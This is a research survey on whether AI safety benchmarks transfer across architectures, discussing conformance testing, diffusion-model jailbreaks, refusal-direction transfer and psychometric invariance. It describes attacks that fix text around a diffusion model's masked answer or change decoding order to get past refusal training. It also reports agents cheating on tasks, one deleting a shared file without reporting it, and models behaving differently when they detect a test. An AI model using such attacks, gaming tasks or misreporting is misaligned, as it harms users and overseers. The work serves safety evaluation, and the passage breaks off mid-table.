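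One suite can serve unlike products because the hypothesis requires only that some model in the class match the product's behaviour. A chip and a program can both meet this requirement. A new design needs no new suite as long as it belongs to the class.

What a test suite can prove depends on how broad a class of implementations it assumes. Nearly any server behaves like some transition system that accepts all inputs, so that assumption is safe, but it supports only a sound suite. Assuming a deterministic server with at most 50 states supports an exhaustive suite but excludes more products. If a manufacturer brings out a server with 5,000 states, the suite still runs and produces a verdict, but a pass no longer proves conformance, and an engineer could not tell this from the test report alone.

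### How far AI evaluation meets the same conditions

In a behavioural safety evaluation, as in a conformance test, the tester does not look inside the system. The equivalent of the PIXIT is the chat template, system prompt and sampler settings and, for a diffusion model, the number of steps and the length of the mask row. A developer could declare all of these on a form.

However, a PIXIT entry is only meant to make the test possible, whereas a language model's settings, such as Llama-2-7b-chat's template markers, partly determine its behaviour. So a verdict from an AI evaluation applies to a model under particular settings, and the evaluator has to decide which settings allow a fair comparison across architectures.

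The invented protocol's specification gives a finite list of permitted outputs after each trace, so a tester can reach a verdict by looking up the reply. Nobody has such a list for conversations. An AI evaluator starts from a word such as "harmful", so the verdict depends on the scorer's judgement as well as the model's output.

Coiera (2023) notes in *The Standard Problem* that engineered standards also contain errors, omissions and ambiguities, that organisations often adopt only parts of them, and that variation between implementations is the norm. He writes that even deciding whether an object counts as a "chair" is a matter of probability. But protocol designers can fix many ambiguities by agreeing on a convention, since it seldom matters much whether the message is "ack" or "ok". An arbitrary convention cannot settle a disagreement about whether a chatbot should discuss drug doses.

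**Random outputs.** *Ioco* allows random behaviour as long as every possible output is permitted. Applied literally to language models, that condition is hopeless. With a temperature above zero and no top-P restriction, every token has some chance of selection, however small, so every text that fits the length limit is a possible answer to every prompt. Such a model would fail any specification that forbade even one text. Evaluators therefore replace the subset condition with a limit on probability:

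$$P(\text{harmful output} \mid \sigma) \le \varepsilon$$

Someone now has to choose $\varepsilon$, and a pass becomes a statistical estimate. A model with a 1% chance of answering a particular request harmfully would complete 300 independent runs without a harmful answer about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a harmful answer, and the result holds only for that request, under those settings, and if the scorer makes no mistakes. A single harmful answer no longer means that the model fails, because a model within the limit will occasionally produce one.

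With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A language model has a finite number of states in principle, because a computer has finite memory, but that number is too large to help in designing a test suite. Protocol testers also face more inputs than they can try, so they assume that some are interchangeable, for example that a server that handles one valid file name will handle others. They can often check that assumption against the specification or the code. With a language model, rewording a request may change the answer, and no specification defines which wordings are equivalent.

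The choice of cases also affects what a failure rate means. Coiera argues that even conformance tests should reflect the distribution of real-world tasks, instead of only checking predetermined cases on a bench. If a protocol requirement allows no exceptions, an implementation that violates it once does not conform, however rare the input. But a harmful-response rate is an average over test items, so it changes when the mix of items changes.

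A language model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, a problem discussed in a later section. Strictly speaking, the test hypothesis still holds. A model that refuses whenever a prompt looks artificial still behaves like some fixed mathematical model, with the artificial wording as one of its inputs. But evaluators cannot infer the model's behaviour in ordinary use from its behaviour on the suite, because the two sets of prompts are no longer interchangeable.

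These difficulties also arise in ordinary software testing. Tretmans lists underspecification, nondeterminism, large state spaces and test selection among its challenges. Protocol engineers can often contain them by writing a stricter specification or limiting the class of products, but AI evaluators have much less control over either.

The test hypothesis also shows where architecture matters. With fixed weights and settings, an autoregressive transformer, a state-space model and a diffusion model all behave like some random function from contexts to texts. (The tester must also reset a recurrent model's state before each test, as protocol testers do with a server.) This version of the hypothesis is true of all of them, but it is too weak to imply anything about untried prompts.

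An evaluator needs a stronger assumption to draw conclusions about untried prompts, such as that a model which refuses a request in English and in slang will refuse it in most other wordings. Evidence for such assumptions comes mostly from autoregressive models. A diffusion model may satisfy them too, but it could also be like the server with 5,000 states.

### Published behaviour specifications

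Developers have begun to publish documents describing how their models should behave, which supply part of the missing specification. OpenAI (2025) described its Model Spec as an outline of how the models behind its products are intended to behave. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

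The Spec ranks instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that root-level instructions can come only from the Spec, that a user can explicitly override user-level principles, and that guidelines are weak defaults that context can displace. These levels resemble the compulsory and optional parts of a protocol, and they let a tester work out which instruction should take precedence in many conflicts.

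Some of the rules are easy to turn into test purposes. Under one new note, the model must not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act. A tester could forbid an agent to delete a file, give it a second agent to command, and set a job that would be easier with the file gone. The first agent fails if it orders the deletion and passes if it finishes the job and the file survives. The result is inconclusive if the agent never gets far enough for the file to matter. The tester needs only the log and the file system, so the same test could run on a diffusion model that can operate as an agent.

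Under a root-level rule quoted by Mowshowitz, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. A tester can therefore count a harmful side effect as a failure even if the model thought it was being tested. The rule does not ensure that the model will obey it.

Many other provisions don't specify exactly which outputs are permitted. Suppose a user tells a model to send an angry email. The Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, lets the model point out "when appropriate" that the user might regret sending it. But the model must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. So a model that refuses solely because it predicts regret would fail, and one that mentions the risk and then follows the user's decision would pass. If a model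 sends the email at once without comment, the verdict depends on whether a warning was appropriate. That depends on how angry the email is, who will receive it and what the user has said before, so two careful scorers could disagree.

OpenAI intends some of this openness. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. The earlier *our approach to the model spec* says that the preamble, a statement of general aims, should help resolve ambiguities. A protocol designer would regard a situation the instructions do not address as a gap to close or a case in which any behaviour conforms. Under the Spec, the model's behaviour there can still be right or wrong, but the text does not fully determine which.

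The five values can also conflict, and Mowshowitz thinks they often do. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, so they give little guidance for difficult cases. If he is right, a test suite built from those examples would give reliable verdicts mostly when the right answer was already clear. It could still catch gross failures, which may be worth doing on an unfamiliar architecture, but a pass would reveal little about the model's judgement.

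Behavioural tests also cannot cover the whole document. OpenAI points out that it includes commitments about deployment and the intent behind training, which go beyond directly measurable behaviour. An outsider would have to check those through records or audits.

The Spec also doesn't describe what any product currently does. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report, quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Conformance testing keeps the requirements separate from the PICS, in which the supplier declares the features a product supports. On a comparable form for language models, the developer would state whether a given model follows each rule, under what settings and how reliably. Testers could then distinguish a known shortfall from a false claim.

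Revisions to the specification also complicate testing. The October update moved the principle "control and communicate side effects" from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. A tester who used the old ranking might fail a model for something the new version allows, although Mowshowitz reports that Claude Opus, an AI model, judged that the change makes no functional difference. Testers should at least state which version of the specification each verdict is based on.

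The biggest limitation for comparisons across architectures may be that each document belongs to one developer. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. The same answer could comply with one developer's document and violate another's. Someone comparing an OpenAI model with another company's diffusion model would have to judge both by one of the two developers' documents or write a common standard. A refusal benchmark's rubric is already such a standard, though it covers a much narrower range of behaviour.

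## Do tests written for ordinary language models reach the failures of other architectures?

A test can find a failure only if one of its items can trigger that failure. Most safety benchmarks consist of typed requests, which are nearly all that an ordinary user of an autoregressive chatbot controls. Diffusion models also accept other kinds of input, so existing test items may miss some of their failures. State-space models have an interface much closer to that of transformers, and the evidence about them is more encouraging.

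### Text around a diffusion model's answer

Mo and colleagues gave four diffusion models 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and the misuse requests from JailbreakBench, two benchmarks written for autoregressive models. Each model answered in six decoding orders, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful. In the first condition, the models received only the request, as in an ordinary benchmark. In other conditions, they also fixed text after the masked answer or on both sides of it. The harmful-response rates below are averages over the decoding orders, and the ranges cover both sets of requests and two lengths of added text.

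| Model | Request alone | Text fixed after the answer | Text fixed before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 1–3% | 56–73% | 87–90% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 2–3% | 42–72% | 83–93% |
| LLaDA-MoE | 0% | 8–12% | 58–60% |
| Dream | 0% | 11–36% | 60–81% |

A developer who ran either benchmark in the usual way would have concluded that all four models refuse reliably, and would have missed large differences between them. LLaDA and LLaDA-MoE were at most three points apart on requests alone, but adding text after the answer raised LLaDA's rate to at least 56% and LLaDA-MoE's to no more than 12%.

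LLaDA still gave harmful answers to 29–36% of the requests when the added text warned about the consequences of the harmful act instead of encouraging it. Longer text was not always more effective than shorter text. Mo and colleagues think LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5 follow instructions too poorly to handle the longer text, because the models sometimes discussed whatever it mentioned and never carried out the request.

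Architecture accounts for only part of the highest figures. The last column includes text fixed at the start of the answer, which anyone running an autoregressive model can fix too. Only models that fill in masks also allow text to be fixed after the answer, and that text alone produced rates of 8–73%. All four models are diffusion models, so the results include no comparison with an autoregressive model given a fixed opening.

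Whether the extra conditions matter for a product depends on who can supply text around the masks. In a chat service that offers only a prompt box, the company controls everything outside the prompt. But Mo and colleagues mention completing blocks of code and filling in table cells as natural uses for these models, and in both cases the user's file supplies the text on either side of the gap. If a model's weights can be downloaded, anyone can supply the surrounding text.

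In conformance-testing terms, a benchmark of typed requests uses one point of control, the prompt, while a diffusion model has several. To cover the rest, an evaluator has to list every input a user can set and vary each one. Even then, a fixed list of test conditions may miss failures. When Mo and colleagues had a program search for the text and settings most effective against each model, the attacks succeeded almost every time on all four models.

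### Answer length and decoding order

The length of the masked answer also changed the results, even with no added text. The average harmful-response rate was about 1% for answers of 128 or 256 tokens and about 14% for answers of 1,024. Mo and colleagues suggest that a longer answer gives the model more opportunities to drift into unsafe material. A laboratory that set the length to SORRY-Bench's limit of 1,024 tokens could therefore report a much higher harmful-response rate for the same model than one that chose 256.

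With text fixed around the answer, the rate peaked at an answer length of 256 or 512 tokens and fell at 1,024, because many of the longest answers were repetitive or meaningless. So the same increase in length that made the models less safe in the other condition made them less coherent in this one, and it was necessary to read the answers to tell which had happened.

A similar problem affects decoding order. On requests alone, the order made almost no difference, with rates of 0–2% for all six. With text on both sides, the rate on the AdvBench requests was 63% for random order and 90% for left to right (both with the shorter text). Mo and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the poorer quality of text written in random order. This is a real example of the earlier thought experiment, in which an incapable model scored low without refusing.

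Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, explain a similar result differently. They gave LLaDA harmful requests disguised to get past its safety training, and varied how randomly it chose which predictions to keep. More randomness lowered the share of harmful answers. In their account, the usual rule keeps the most confident predictions and discards slightly less confident tokens that would have begun a refusal, and randomness makes those tokens more likely to be kept. Randomness also raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to another language model. Higher perplexity usually indicates worse writing.

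Both explanations could be partly right, and a harmful-response rate cannot separate them. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on US crimes, includes a check that could help. The smallest model it tested, Gemma-2B, had low harm scores, which could have reflected either refusal or an inability to give detailed instructions. The scorer classed 63–92% of Gemma-2B's answers as refusals, depending on the attack, and the rest were about as specific as those of larger models, which suggests that refusal explains the low scores. Counting refusals in the same way for a diffusion model under random order would show how much of its low harmful-response rate comes from declining.

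The order in which a model writes its text matters more for other properties, such as privacy. In a privacy test by Mo and colleagues, the model plays the manager of a database and a user asks for information that it should keep private. With the prompt alone, the average leak rate was 54% when the model wrote in random order and 23% when it wrote from right to left. An evaluator who had concluded from the harmful requests that order could be ignored would have been wrong about privacy.

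### Why refusal training may not protect every order of writing

Safety training is called shallow when it changes little beyond the first few tokens of an answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains how this can arise. An autoregressive model that has begun an answer with an apology tends to go on to refuse, because ordinary training has taught it to continue a text consistently. Safety training can therefore produce a full refusal just by making a refusing opening likely.

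The shortcut depends on the model writing the opening first. A diffusion model may write it last, when the body of a harmful answer could already be in place. But Mo and colleagues found harmful-response rates of only 0–1% on plain requests when they made a diffusion model write from right to left, so its refusals of those requests don't depend solely on writing the opening first.

One reason may be that these models refuse early in time, as well as near the beginning of the text. An autoregressive model writes in order, so the two always coincide. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Beyond Token Positions* by fixing a short refusal at different places in an otherwise masked answer, before the first step. They used the base version of LLaDA, which has had no safety training and gave unsafe answers to 86% of the requests. That rate fell to 8% with the refusal at the very start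 of the answer, and to 42% with it three-quarters of the way through. An early refusal therefore reduced unsafe answers wherever it was placed, but most at the start.

The influence of safety training fades over the course of writing. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, measured this by comparing two safety-trained versions of LLaDA with the base model. They let the base model write harmful answers to 150 requests. They then went through each answer in the order of writing and compared the two models' predictions for the next position to be filled, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

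$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^{\text{aligned}} \,\|\, q^{\text{base}}) = \sum_v q^{\text{aligned}}(v)\,\ln\frac{q^{\text{aligned}}(v)}{q^{\text{base}}(v)}$$

Here $q(v)$ is the probability that a model gives to token $v$. In an invented example with only two possible tokens, the trained model gives "sorry" a probability of 90% and the base model gives it 1%, so the divergence is about 3.8. If both models give it 1%, the divergence is zero, and safety training has made no difference at that point.

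The divergence between the trained and untrained models' predictions was high in the first few steps and soon fell, whether the answer was written left to right, in order of confidence or in random order. Once a small part of a harmful answer was in place, the trained models predicted much the same continuation as the untrained one. This explains why fixed text is so effective. It puts the model in a state it would normally reach only after several steps without refusing, when its safety training has little influence left.

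Li and colleagues found that timing also matters when trying to prevent harmful answers. They forced LLaDA to start its answer with "Sorry", and varied when they did this during a run of 64 steps. The earlier they did it, the fewer harmful answers LLaDA gave to disguised requests.

This evidence does not establish that the architecture makes the weakness inevitable. Jeung and colleagues trained LLaDA further using several methods. Conventional refusal training teaches the model to produce whole refusals, while VRPO, a preference-based method, teaches it to favour some answers over others. Their own method, A2D, hides parts of a harmful answer and teaches the model to fill each gap with an end-of-text marker, wherever the gap is. The table gives attack success rates for plain harmful requests and for an attack that places fixed text around the masks.

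| Further training given to LLaDA | Plain requests | Fixed text around the masks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 82.9% |
| Refusal training | 5.0% | 79.6% |
| VRPO | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| A2D | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Refusal training reduced the rate on plain requests by about two-thirds but barely changed it under the attack. VRPO and A2D differed by 0.4 points on plain requests and by almost 44 points under attack, so an evaluator who saw only the plain-request results could not have told which version was robust. A2D wrongly refused none of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, so its low rate did not come from refusing everything.

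Changing the sampler can also make a large difference to safety, even without changing the weights. Li and colleagues added controlled randomness to the early steps and a check that finds and rewrites unsafe blocks of text. Across four diffusion models and six kinds of attack, the average attack success rate fell from 47.9% to 14.7%. Anyone who replaces a diffusion model's sampler to gain speed therefore needs to repeat the safety test.

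### What transformers and state-space models have in common

State-space and recurrent models generate text from left to right and take the same prompts as transformers, so they have no gap in the middle of an answer for a user to exploit. But a harmful request may still have a different effect inside them. Bosco and Srinivasan examined this with a harm detector, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activations whether the prompt is harmful.

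They trained the detector on a transformer and then applied it to Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model. The two models represent a prompt by different lists of numbers, so the detector could not simply be copied across. Instead, they ran the same prompts through both models and looked for the rotation that best lined up the two sets of activations:

$$R^* = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert XR - Y \rVert^2$$

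Each row of $X$ holds the transformer's activations for one prompt, and the same row of $Y$ holds Falcon-Mamba's. The condition $R^\top R = I$ means the mapping can rotate or reflect the space but not stretch or bend it. A more flexible mapping could have produced a harm detector from unrelated features, so its success would have shown little.

They scored the detector by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After rotation, it scored 1.00 on Falcon-Mamba, even when the two kinds of prompt had matching wording and length. A detector trained directly on Falcon-Mamba also scored 1.00. In a harder test, they held out the most difficult category of prompts during training, and the rotated detector scored 0.75, compared with 0.78 for Falcon-Mamba's own. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched pairs, pairing the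 transformer's activations for one prompt with Falcon-Mamba's for another, the score fell to 0.33. The detector also scored 1.00 on RWKV-6, a recurrent model, compared with 0.43 for a shuffled control.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because a rotation can turn any single direction into any other, and Bosco and Srinivasan fitted theirs on both harmful and harmless prompts. The results on the held-out category are better evidence. A rotation that only matched up the two groups would be unlikely to perform almost as well as the model's own detector on a kind of harm left out of training, or to decline when that detector did.

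Removing the transferred direction from a model's activations made it answer requests it would otherwise have refused, roughly as often as removing the direction found in that model did. Removing a random direction had much less effect. The result was weaker for RWKV-6.

This gives some support to using ordinary refusal benchmarks on state-space models. Part of what makes a transformer refuse an item is also present in the state-space model, in nearly the same form, and contributes to refusal there too. A list of plainly harmful requests that measures refusal in Llama therefore probably measures something related in Falcon-Mamba.

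The two models may still refuse at different rates. A detector could identify harm almost perfectly from Falcon-Mamba's activations, yet one kind of attack succeeded on 98% of prompts. The success rate fell to 5% only when Bosco and Srinivasan used the detector to trigger an intervention that pushed the model towards refusal. Wang and colleagues found something similar in LLaDA, where refusal words became likely at some stage in 98% of unsafe answers, but the sampler kept them in only 4%.

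A shared representation of harm is also no evidence about weaknesses that do not involve recognising harm. A state-space model could recognise every harmful request and still lose an earlier safety instruction from its fixed-size memory. Even for the detector-based defence, Bosco and Srinivasan had to choose the layers and the strength of the push separately for each model, and copying one model's values to another failed. They did not test any diffusion models.

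### Similarity as a predictor of shared failures

If internal resemblance makes an evaluation more likely to carry over, evaluators could measure that resemblance rather than guess it from the architecture. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) measured it for 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters.

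Their measure uses 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they find the 100 others that a model represents most similarly, and record the links in a graph $G$. The similarity of two models is the share of links that they have in common:

$$m = \frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}$$

If two models agreed on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, their graphs would share 50 links per prompt out of 150 distinct ones, and $m$ would be one third. Because the measure depends only on which prompts are neighbours, two models can score highly even if one's space is a rotated version of the other's. The measure also uses no harmful prompts, so a high score does not simply reflect both models refusing the same things.

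To find out whether the models shared failures, the group gave each one 10,329 attacks (33 methods applied to 313 harmful requests) and collected ten answers to each. They checked how well an attack's strength on one model predicted its success on another. Predictions were generally better for more similar models and never poor for highly similar pairs, so high similarity is a reason to expect shared failures. Low similarity doesn't rule them out, because predictions were also good for some dissimilar pairs.

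Similarity between models appears to cause some of this transfer. When Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests only, the two became more similar, and attacks developed on the imitator worked better on the original.

All 20 models are transformers, so the relationship may not extend to other architectures. But the measure can be applied to state-space models, because it needs only activations for a common set of prompts. For a diffusion model, the tester would first have to decide how many mask tokens to place after the prompt, because the network processes them too and their number may change the activations.

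### Large differences within one architecture

A model's architecture determines which inputs it accepts, but how often it fails on those inputs depends heavily on training. The largest differences in failure rate in this literature are between models that share an architecture. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the base version of LLaDA gave unsafe answers to 86% of plain harmful requests, and the instruction-tuned version to 1%. For Dream, the figures were 66% and 2%.

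Autoregressive models provide equally clear examples. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 models with downloadable weights. On one benchmark, Qwen-2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of harmful prompts and DeepSeek-R1-7B to 29.71%. DeepSeek made its model by further training the 7B mathematical version of Qwen 2.5, so architecture cannot explain the gap.

Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal and unsafe compliance varied less within model families than between them, even across several generations. Llama models very rarely gave unsafe answers but refused many harmless prompts, while Qwen models refused few. They conclude that training after the initial stage shapes safety behaviour more than architecture does. Their data don't quite establish this, because the differences between families were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for over-refusal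 and 0.14 for unsafe answers) and the models they name are all transformers, so architecture hardly varied. The study is evidence that training can have a large effect, but it is weaker evidence that the effect of architecture is small.

Models from one developer don't always behave alike either. In December 2026, the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios across 11 environments and that the testers repeat each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

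Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and the earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 0.8% and 1.1%. The spread among Google's models is far wider than the gap between the two developers' best results, so a shared developer is a poor reason to assume that one model's result carries over to another. The comparison isn't a clean test of architecture, because the weights of Neon and Hydrogen are closed and outsiders cannot tell how far the two models differ from 3.8 Flash in design, size or training.

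*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested one model from each of four generations of Google's Gemma, whose weights anyone can download. The models ranged from 7 to 31 billion parameters. The study used an evolutionary search to develop attacks against each model, keeping the most successful one for each combination of method and topic. The share of attacks that produced a harmful answer was 21% for Gemma 1, 19% for Gemma 2, 34% for Gemma 3 and 12% for Gemma 4.

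Gemma 3 was the first of these generations to handle images, and Mitra suspects that the changes needed for this disturbed its safety training. But Gemma 4 also handles images, and attacks on it succeeded least often. Different training data, a different safety procedure or a greater ability to follow complicated attacks could explain the rise in Gemma 3's rate equally well. Google reports in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) that the new models improved on their predecessors in every category of content safety. Mitra also found an overall improvement, although 53% of the attacks about misinformation still succeeded on Gemma 4.

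The evidence is only suggestive. Mitra ran the search three times per model, and every run on Gemma 3 gave a higher rate than every run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But with so few runs, even a complete separation like this gives a p-value of 0.10. A second, larger judge model also confirmed just 74% of the harmful verdicts Mitra had it check.

Mitra then replayed each set of attacks on the other three generations, where only 1.4–7.9% produced harmful answers. HarmBench's plain requests did no worse, even though they involved no search. They succeeded 11.3% of the time on Gemma 3 and 4.6% on Gemma 4, while attacks developed on other generations succeeded at most 6.7% and 2.8% of the time. The mix of topics was not identical, but tuning attacks to one generation evidently helped little on another. Test items fitted closely to one model's weaknesses can therefore become less useful with the next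 release, even if the model still generates text in the same way.

Fixed benchmarks can still be useful for comparing models. Mitra writes that they would entirely miss the rise and fall in safety across the generations, yet Gemma 3 was also the most vulnerable model and Gemma 4 the least when tested with plain HarmBench requests. These tests did underestimate how often a determined attacker would succeed against each model. Evaluators may therefore be able to keep using old items for longer when they want a ranking than when they need the rate of failure under attack.

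### Comparisons that hold training closer to constant

Several architectures released together by one developer offer a better comparison than models from different companies. IBM's Granite 4.0 collection includes models of several designs, and the model card for *granite-4.0-h-tiny* gives results for four of them on two safety tests, SALAD-Bench and AttaQ, where higher scores are better.

| Granite 4.0 model | Design | SALAD-Bench | AttaQ |
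|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 40 attention layers | 97.06 | 86.05 |
| H Micro | 4 attention and 36 state-space layers | 96.28 | 84.44 |
| H Tiny | Same mixture of layers, with experts | 97.77 | 86.61 |
| H Small | Same mixture of layers, with experts | 97.30 | 86.64 |

Scores dropped by less than one point on the first test and less than two on the second when state-space layers replaced nine-tenths of the attention layers. The four models probably had the same safety training, since they belong to one collection, but this is not certain. If they did, architecture made little difference to these scores. Every model scored close to the maximum on SALAD-Bench, though, which left little room for differences. The table also cannot show failures that neither test tries to trigger. Diffusion models looked equally good on plain requests.

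The two Granite models with experts did slightly better than the others, but the cause is unclear because H Small also has 32 billion parameters to H Micro's 3 billion. LLaDA-MoE resisted text after the answer far better than LLaDA did, but the cause is again unclear because its developers trained it separately. Neither comparison varies the number of experts that process each token, and a safety test run at the developer's default number doesn't show how the model behaves at other settings.

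Latent-reasoning models reason in internal vectors instead of written text. A benchmark that scores only final answers can run on them unchanged. But if a benchmark checks the written reasoning for signs of bad intent, there is no text to check, so a result of "no warning signs found" would be worthless.

Some researchers have compared pairs of models that match more closely. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) looks for adversarial prompts that exploit the state of a state-space model, and compares Mamba-2.8b with the transformer Pythia-2.8b. Both models have 2.8 billion parameters, were trained on the same text and accept prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, so a failure found only in Mamba would be hard to attribute to differences in training data or size. But neither model has been fine-tuned, so the comparison cannot show whether safety training works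 equally well in both architectures.

Olmo Hybrid could help answer this question. It combines attention with recurrent layers, and its developers compared it with Olmo 3, their earlier transformer, after further training based on Olmo 3's recipe. The hybrid did better on tests of knowledge and worse on long chains of reasoning. The developers expect that adapting the training data to the hybrid would improve its reasoning, so even identical training may favour the architecture it was designed for. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) leaves the effect of the change in architecture on safety to future work.

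## Do the items measure the same thing in different groups of models?

Even a test that can trigger a new model's failures may not measure that model on the same scale as older ones. For the scale to be the same, models with the same overall tendency to refuse must be equally likely to refuse each item, whatever their architecture. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance, and they test for it to check whether a questionnaire works the same way in two countries or whether an exam question favours one sex. Sühr and colleagues call it a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations, and researchers have recently begun to apply the same tests to language models.

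### Levels of invariance

Suppose a judge rates every answer for safety on a graded scale. A standard factor model writes the score of system $i$ on item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = \tau_j + \lambda_j\,\theta_i + \delta_{ij}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the system's level of the construct, such as its disposition to refuse harmful requests. The loading $\lambda_j$ is the expected rise in score per unit of the construct, and the intercept $\tau_j$ is the expected score of a system at $\theta = 0$. The residual $\delta_{ij}$ covers everything else that affects the score. A researcher fits this equation in two groups and checks which parameters match. Each level in the table adds a requirement to the one above it.

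| Level | What the groups must share | Comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same items reflect the same constructs | None between scores, only between the structures of the test |
| Metric | Loadings | Differences between systems within each group |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Average scores of the groups |
| Strict | Residual variances | Also how widely scores scatter, and so how many systems cross a threshold by chance |

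Even configural invariance would fail if passing an item depended on refusal in one architecture and on memory in another. If clumsy phrasing lowered every diffusion model's score by half a point on every item, metric invariance would hold but scalar invariance would not.

Someone choosing between two particular models needs more than scalar invariance. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, points out that it guarantees equal expected scores for systems with equal levels of the construct, whereas a practitioner sees the score and has to infer the level. For an old group $R$ and a new group $F$, the difference in expected level between two systems with the same total score is

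$$\Delta = \kappa\,(1-\omega_F) + (\omega_F - \omega_R)\,C$$

In this formula $\kappa$ is how far the new group's average level lies above the old group's, and $\omega$ is the share of the variation in scores within a group that the construct accounts for. $C$ is the score's distance from the old group's average, converted to units of the construct. Part of any score is luck, so the best estimate of a model's level lies between its score and its group's average. Suppose the new group is on average one unit less inclined to refuse ($\kappa=-1$) and $\omega$ is 0.8 in both groups. A model from the new group is then expected to be 0.2 units less inclined to refuse than one from the old group with the same score. With $\omega = 0.95$, the difference shrinks to 0.05. Equal scores can therefore indicate different levels of the construct even when every item works perfectly in both groups, but the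 difference is small if the test is reliable.

### Item response theory

Most safety items produce a pass or a fail, not a graded score. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, models the chance of a pass. In its two-parameter form,

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The difficulty $b$ is the level of $\theta$ at which a system passes half the time. The discrimination $a$ sets how steeply the chance of passing rises around that point. For a refusal test, passing means refusing a harmful request, so only models with a strong disposition to refuse will pass a "difficult" item.

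An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when models from different groups have different chances of passing it despite being matched on the construct. For example, suppose two equally safe models from different families, both at $\theta = 1$, are given an item with $a = 1$. If the item's difficulty is 0 in the first family and 1 in the second, the first model passes it 73% of the time and the second 50%. The effect on the overall score depends on how many items show DIF. In a test of 400 items, ten items like this one would separate the two models by about 2.3 passes, or 0.6 percentage points. If all 400 behaved this way, the gap would be 23 points.

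Discrimination can also differ between groups. Suppose $b = 0$ in both families, but $a$ is 1.5 in the first and 0.6 in the second. At $\theta = 1$, models from the first family pass more often (82% against 65%), but at $\theta = -1$ they pass less often (18% against 35%). Psychometricians call this non-uniform DIF because which family passes more often depends on $\theta$.

Loadings and intercepts in factor analysis play much the same roles as $a$ and $b$ here. According to Thissen's *A Selective Intellectual History of Differential Item Functioning Analysis*, invariance in factor analysis and the absence of DIF in item response theory have become equivalent ideas. But choosing item response theory changes what a score means. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) notes that equally accurate models may get different ability estimates, because an error counts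 differently depending on how strongly the item discriminates.

The formula contains only the difference $\theta - b$, so if every item were one unit harder for diffusion models, the results would look the same as if diffusion models were one unit less inclined to refuse. A DIF analysis can find items that behave differently from the rest of the test, but it cannot detect a shift that all items share. Briggs's course text, *Differential Item Functioning*, calls this the fundamental problem: if all items are biased against a group, matching on the test's own scores cannot distinguish bias from a real difference.

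Several plausible effects of architecture would shift all the items together. The length of a diffusion model's mask row applies to every item, and so would a scorer's leniency towards oddly phrased answers. To detect such a shift, researchers need either evidence from outside the test or a set of items, called anchors, that they are willing to assume work alike in both groups.

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) compared translated versions of two benchmarks, one on school mathematics and one on general knowledge, using about 100 models for each. As anchors, they chose the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They used these to align each language's scale with English, then tested whether the remaining items had shifted. The instability came from particular items rather than from whole languages.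 On the mathematics test, the languages agreed far better about which items were difficult (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about which discriminated well (0.19). If a change of architecture acts at all like a change of language, which nobody has established, an old test's difficulty estimates would be safer to reuse than its discrimination estimates.

### The Mantel–Haenszel test

The Mantel–Haenszel test is the most widely used test for DIF that does not require an item response model. It compares an established group with a new one, one item at a time.

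The tester first gives every model the whole test and sorts the models into bands by total score, so that each band holds models with similar overall levels of refusal. Within each band, the tester counts how many models from each group passed a given item. The table shows invented counts for one item, with 50 models per group.

| Band | Established group: pass / fail | New group: pass / fail | Odds ratio |
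|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 / 6 | 4 / 16 | 2.7 |
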